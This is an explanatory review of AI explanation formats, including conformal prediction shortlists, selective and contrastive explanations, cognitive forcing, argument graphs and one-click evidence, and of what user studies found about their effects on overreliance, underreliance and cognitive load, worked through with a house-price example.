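A designer who thinks 18 reasons about a house are too many can remove a price, remove some of the reasons, or keep everything and change when or how people see it. Such changes do not reliably help. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved people's reliance on AI in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

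### Dropping unlikely options

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's answer into a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right one. To predict house prices, for example, we could take 99 houses whose prices we already know and score each as one minus the probability the model gave to its true price. A high score means the model was badly wrong about that house. We then sort the scores and use the 90th lowest as a threshold. For a new house, we score each possible price the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

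If the new house is of the same kind as the 99, the score of its true price is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the true price is on the shortlist.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so a price needs a probability of at least 20% to stay on the list. For the old house with average construction, the probabilities were 69% for "low", 27% for "medium" and 4% for "high", so "high" drops out and 12 reasons remain. For a house with an 85% probability of being low-priced, only "low" would stay, with six reasons.

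*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such shortlists with 450 people. Participants named objects photographed from odd angles, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal shortlist. The models used are now old. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often (92% to 98% of the time), but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers rather than three.

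People were more accurate with the conformal lists than with lists of three in every task. On the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. When the researchers repeated that task with conformal lists averaging 2.8 answers, accuracy was 56.9%. But conformal lists made people clearly faster in only one task, and on the Reddit comments the people without help were fastest. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading a list takes mental effort, which can cancel out the time it saves, but they did not measure cognitive load.

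The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer. A list of one is a recommendation, so part of the gain came from cases where the list offered no choice. In a for-and-against display, a list of one would give the user reasons about one price and nothing to compare it with. A designer could require at least two options but would probably lose some of the gain in accuracy.

Like the three highlighted diagnoses in Miller's interface, a shortlist can leave out the right answer. The 90% guarantee limits how often this happens on average, but the rate could be much higher for unusual houses. Cresswell and colleagues cite a proposal by Straitouri and colleagues to let experts choose only from the list. Experts could not correct an omission under this design, so if the list missed the right answer one time in ten, their accuracy could not exceed 90%.

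When people are free to ignore the list, overreliance means choosing a listed answer when the right one is missing. Cresswell and colleagues did not report how often people did this. Participants chose from the conformal list about as often as it contained the right answer (95% and 94% of the time, respectively, for the photographed objects), but the times they chose an answer outside the list may not have been the times the right answer was missing from it.

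None of these lists came with reasons, which people may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that the best way to use a conformal shortlist is not fully defined. Someone who knows only that the price is probably "low" or "medium" has no rule for choosing between them. Arguments for and against each price would help with that choice, so the two formats could complement each other, though none of these experiments combined them.

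### Dropping reasons

A designer can also keep all three prices and show fewer reasons for each. The system in *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses human input on a few examples to predict which parts of the model's reasoning will fit the recipient's preferences, and shows only those parts. The input can come from the recipient or from a panel of similar users. Selective explanations showed promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions, but Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to letting people give their own input. People who have just said what matters to them may think harder about the case, however long the explanation is.

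Selecting reasons by preference can also hide the evidence a person most needs. Suppose a buyer thinks the age of a house is irrelevant, so the system leaves it out. In the earlier table of weights, the total for "low" falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and the total for "medium" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so "medium" takes the lead. This is an improvement if the buyer is right about age, but otherwise the display has removed the one fact that might have corrected the mistake.

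Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe partial explanations as a kind of cognitive forcing, in which the system withholds part of its reasoning so that users have to work out the rest. Selective explanations, by contrast, leave out reasons to save readers effort. The same shortened list could have either effect, depending on whether readers realise that something is missing.

The simplest way to shorten the house display is to keep only the strongest reasons. Showing the two strongest reasons for each price and the strongest one against it would halve the number of reasons from 18 to nine.

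| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strongest reasons for | +1.0, +0.6 | +1.2, +0.9 | +0.4, +0.4 |
| Strongest reason against | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| **Total of the reasons shown** | **+1.4** | **+1.6** | **−0.9** |
| Weight left out | −0.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| **Full total** | **+1.2** | **+0.1** | **−2.8** |

"Medium" now scores 1.6 and "low" 1.4, whereas with all the evidence "medium" scores 0.1 and "low" 1.2. The order changes because the display keeps the two strong reasons for "medium" but drops three of the four moderate reasons against it. The remaining statements are all true, but a careful reader who adds up their weights will choose the wrong price.

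One safeguard is to show the full total under each shortened list. Readers can then see that the reasons listed for "medium" add up to far more than its total of 0.1, so the list must leave out something important. But readers may fixate on the highest total.

The display could instead show the weight of the reasons it leaves out. Under "medium" it would add a line such as "three more reasons against, −1.5 in all". The reader can then see that most of the case against "medium" is missing, without being given a direct ranking of the prices. With one such line per price, the reader has 12 items to consider instead of 18. The line should give the omitted support and the omitted objections separately, because a reason worth +1.0 and another worth −1.0 would otherwise cancel out.

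A better rule for trimming would also help. If the display keeps every reason with a weight of at least 0.5 in either direction, 11 reasons remain and the totals are 1.6 for "low", 0.1 for "medium" and −3.4 for "high", which is the right order. But the order is sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it to 0.6 removes all four objections to "medium", which then leads "low" by 2.1 to 1.6.

The system has the full totals, so it can check whether a trimmed explanation still ranks the options correctly and add reasons until it does. It should also check the gaps between totals. With two reasons for and two against each price, the totals are 1.2 for "low" and 1.1 for "medium". The order is correct, but the prices look nearly tied when the real gap is 1.1.

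### Explaining only the difference from a likely answer

Someone who already has an answer in mind may only need to know why another answer is better. For two prices, subtracting one column of weights from the other reduces 12 numbers to six. In the house example, age, fireplaces, kitchen and air conditioning together favour "low" over "medium" by 3.6, while construction and location favour "medium" by 2.5. The difference is 1.1, as in the full table, so the comparison between these two prices is preserved. However, the reader loses the evidence on "high" and can no longer tell whether a feature supports one price or merely counts less strongly against it than against the other.

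In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one participant had to choose an exercise for Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The one-sided explanation recommended pilates based on its intensity, Natalie's goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive version compared pilates with resistance training, which it described as the exercise many people would choose. According to this version, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for flexibility. It left out the points on which the two exercises were equally good.

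The researchers analysed results from 628 people. Each chose among seven exercises for each of 14 fictional characters, with help from a simulated AI that was right about ten of the characters and explanations written by GPT-4. They also made five choices without AI beforehand and five afterwards, to test whether they had learned anything.

| Format | Accuracy with the AI | Overreliance | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
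|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The shorter explanation did not significantly change accuracy while people had the AI, and it did not reduce overreliance. It had an advantage when they had to work alone. People who had never had the AI scored 32% on the final choices. Participants rated mental demand in a single question at the end, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the group without AI.

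The improvement in skill matters if the AI may be unavailable or wrong later, but the experiment tested people immediately afterwards, so the learning may not last. It is also unclear how much the improvement depends on predicting the user's likely answer. People who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41% afterwards, compared with 47% for those who saw the predicted contrast, and the difference was only marginally significant. The predicted contrast also benefited people unevenly. Those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reached 52%, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

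The format may have had no effect on overreliance because of how the researchers built the AI's mistakes. When the AI recommended a wrong exercise, they contrasted it with another wrong exercise that people were less likely to pick. The right answer was still in the menu, but the explanation gave no reasons for it. Buçinca and colleagues think participants compared two poor options and took the better one. In real use, the option people would probably choose is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, so people might catch more errors with this format than they did here.

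Asking users to answer first usually reduces overreliance, but it did not in this experiment. The researchers suggest that an argument aimed at the user's own choice is more persuasive than a general one, which may have cancelled out the benefit of thinking first. Ghosh and colleagues list contrastive explanations among the formats that have reduced overreliance, but this experiment does not support that.

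### Whether the selector steers the choice

All of these formats let someone decide what the user sees, and that person can steer the user's choice without saying anything false. For example, the rule that kept two reasons for each price and one against made a low-priced house look medium-priced, which would favor a seller.

Whoever divides up the evidence has some influence over the result even when the display is complete. Leaving reasons out gives whoever chooses them another way to influence it, and the user can't detect this from the reasons that remain.

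Designers can limit the problem by choosing a rule in advance and applying it to every option. But the rule in the house example treated all three prices alike and still reversed their order, so designers should also test the rule on past cases and publish how often trimming changes the leading option. If the changes usually favour the seller or the AI's own answer, the rule is biased, even if nobody intended it to be.

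Such a test requires weights for the full set of reasons. When a language model writes the arguments without weights, there is no full total to compare against. Researchers would instead have to give some people the long version and others the short one, and see whether the two groups choose differently. Users could also open the omitted reasons, which would help those who bother to.

### Making people ask, wait or answer first

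Cognitive forcing avoids the problem of selection, because users can still see all the content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. In one, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds. In the third, they answered first and could then change their answer.

The task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. In a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient. The results below are for finding the ingredient to replace.

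| When people saw the advice | Overreliance | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Difficulty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 49% | 42% | 3.66 |
| At once | 64% | 8% | 56% | 2.86 |
| On request, after a wait or after answering | 48% | 27% | 57% | 2.84 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points without making the task feel harder, although people rated the system as more complex. In cases where the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether a 30-second wait works better than a button. When the researchers also counted which replacement people chose, overreliance was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

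Overall accuracy hardly changed even though people caught more errors, so they must have rejected more good advice. The researchers did not report this underreliance, but we can estimate it. Three of every 12 scored suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy on the right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%.

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by five when the advice was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Small errors in the averages could change this figure a lot, but forcing involves the same kind of trade-off as the for-and-against format.

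A for-and-against display could put its lists behind buttons, make users wait, or ask them to answer first. Buttons let people avoid reading, and more than a third of Kornowicz's participants left at least one list closed at some point. A wait delays every user equally, including those who would have read carefully anyway. Answering first makes people do the whole task alone before they get any help, which removes much of the point of a tool meant to save effort.

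A stricter approach is to give the explanation and never reveal the recommendation. According to Buçinca and colleagues' exercise paper, Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making skills, even when the explanations contained useful facts. Buçinca and colleagues also credit that study and later work with showing that people can learn from explanations alone. But hiding the recommendation can increase underreliance, which more than doubled in Le and colleagues' experiment when people saw only the evidence on one unnamed price.

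### Asking questions about a long answer

Forcing may be harder to design when the AI produces a whole document. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

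The groups did not differ significantly in cognitive load, which participants rated on most of the NASA-TLX scales after each task. Participants did rate a short warm-up task as easier than the others, so the questionnaire could detect some differences in load. The product reviews and the draft about them came to almost 1,500 words, so a question or two may have added little to the effort of reading. When people rated the questions themselves, they found the two kinds together more demanding than the question about assumptions alone.

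The effect on reliance is unclear. Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" question, not with the control group. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any groups.

The results for accuracy contradict each other. People who considered assumptions gave the most accurate feedback on the drafts in the raw figures, but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, where they did significantly worse than the control group. The model reversed the order of all four groups, as well as the difference between tasks with and without errors. We would expect these reversals if the researchers had accidentally coded accurate answers as inaccurate in the model, though there may be another explanation. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the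 experiment is better evidence about load than about accuracy.

### Drawing the arguments as a graph

A different layout may make the same arguments easier to follow. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned a language model's reasoning into a graph in which boxes contain statements and coloured lines mark support or objection. Each box shows a few keywords and displays the full sentence when the user points at it. Users can also collapse parts of the argument. The comparison group read the same reasoning as text with headings and bullet points.

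The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern-completion puzzles. For each of 15 questions, they gave an initial answer, read the system's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The system did not state a recommendation, but its reasoning led to one answer, which was wrong for five questions. The table shows the effect of the graph compared with the text.

| | Logic puzzles | Visual puzzles |
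|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14 points lower | no clear change |
| Rejected right reasoning | no clear change | 19 points higher |
| Corrected the AI's error | 13 points higher | 23 points lower |
| Reported task load | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

The graph helped people resist wrong reasoning in the logic puzzles. Overreliance fell by about 20 points on the hard questions, but there was no benefit on the easy ones. The steps of a logical argument depend on one another, and the graph let people trace them and find the one that failed. Some participants complained about the number of branches, and many said they lost confidence in the system after seeing it make a mistake.

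In the visual puzzles, the graph described shapes in boxes that had no direct connection to the picture. Wang and colleagues think people had to keep both the pattern and the graph in mind, which made the reasoning harder to check. Participants asked for highlighting on the images. Even so, the graph group was more satisfied with its format than the text group was with text, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the worse format.

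The graph also increased reported load in both tasks, although its designers had shortened the text and hidden the details to make it easier to read. People using the graph caught more errors in one task and fewer in the other, so the load score alone would not have been enough to tell in which task the graph was useful.

The house example has no chain of reasoning to trace, so a graph may have little advantage over a table there. A graph would be more useful for linked decisions like those in Yin and colleagues' medical example.

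### Putting the evidence one click away

An explanation can be short if people can easily check what it is based on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

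Participants opened the documents much more often than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked links, which they did about a quarter of the time. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. Having the text on the same screen probably helped, but the task also encouraged checking, and the researchers had told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

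People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation. Only 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of the group without one. The explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking, which is a risk if the explanation is wrong, though it did no measurable harm in this experiment. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

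These figures do not quite measure overreliance and underreliance, because the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which people could choose without thinking that the AI was wrong. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, but people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Warren and colleagues did not report a measure of cognitive load either.

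People with access to evidence may still judge it poorly. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants guessed how reliable the documents were from the writing or the presence of statistics. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, so those most likely to accept a wrong verdict may be the least likely to check it.

In a for-and-against display, each reason could be a short line that the reader can open to see the evidence behind it. A buyer who doubts that the kitchen is good could look at a photograph of it, and a doctor could open the part of an image that counts against melanoma. The display would take less time to scan than full paragraphs and would not have to leave out any reasons.

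### The formats side by side

In this table, "no clear change" means any difference could be due to chance. The underreliance figure for forcing is the estimate calculated above, and the figures for the hidden recommendation come from Le and colleagues' house experiment.

| Format | What it removes or changes | Overreliance | Underreliance | Load measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal shortlist | unlikely options | not reported | not reported | no, only time |
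| Selective explanation | reasons that do not fit the user's preferences | fell, partly because users gave input | unclear | unclear |
| Contrast with a likely answer | shared reasons and all other options | no clear change | not reported | yes, no clear change |
| Advice on request, after a wait or after a first answer | immediate access | fell by 16 points | rose by about 5 points | yes, no clear change |
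| Explanation with the recommendation hidden | the recommendation | fell by about 20 points | rose by more than 23 points | yes, by Kornowicz, no clear change |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | nothing, adds a question | no clear change from control | no clear change | yes, no clear change |
| Argument graph, logic puzzles | full sentences, until the user opens them | fell by 14 points | no clear change | yes, rose |
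| Argument graph, visual puzzles | full sentences, until the user opens them | no clear change | rose by 19 points | yes, rose |
| Source evidence one click away | source text, until the user opens it | no comparison without evidence | no comparison without evidence | no |
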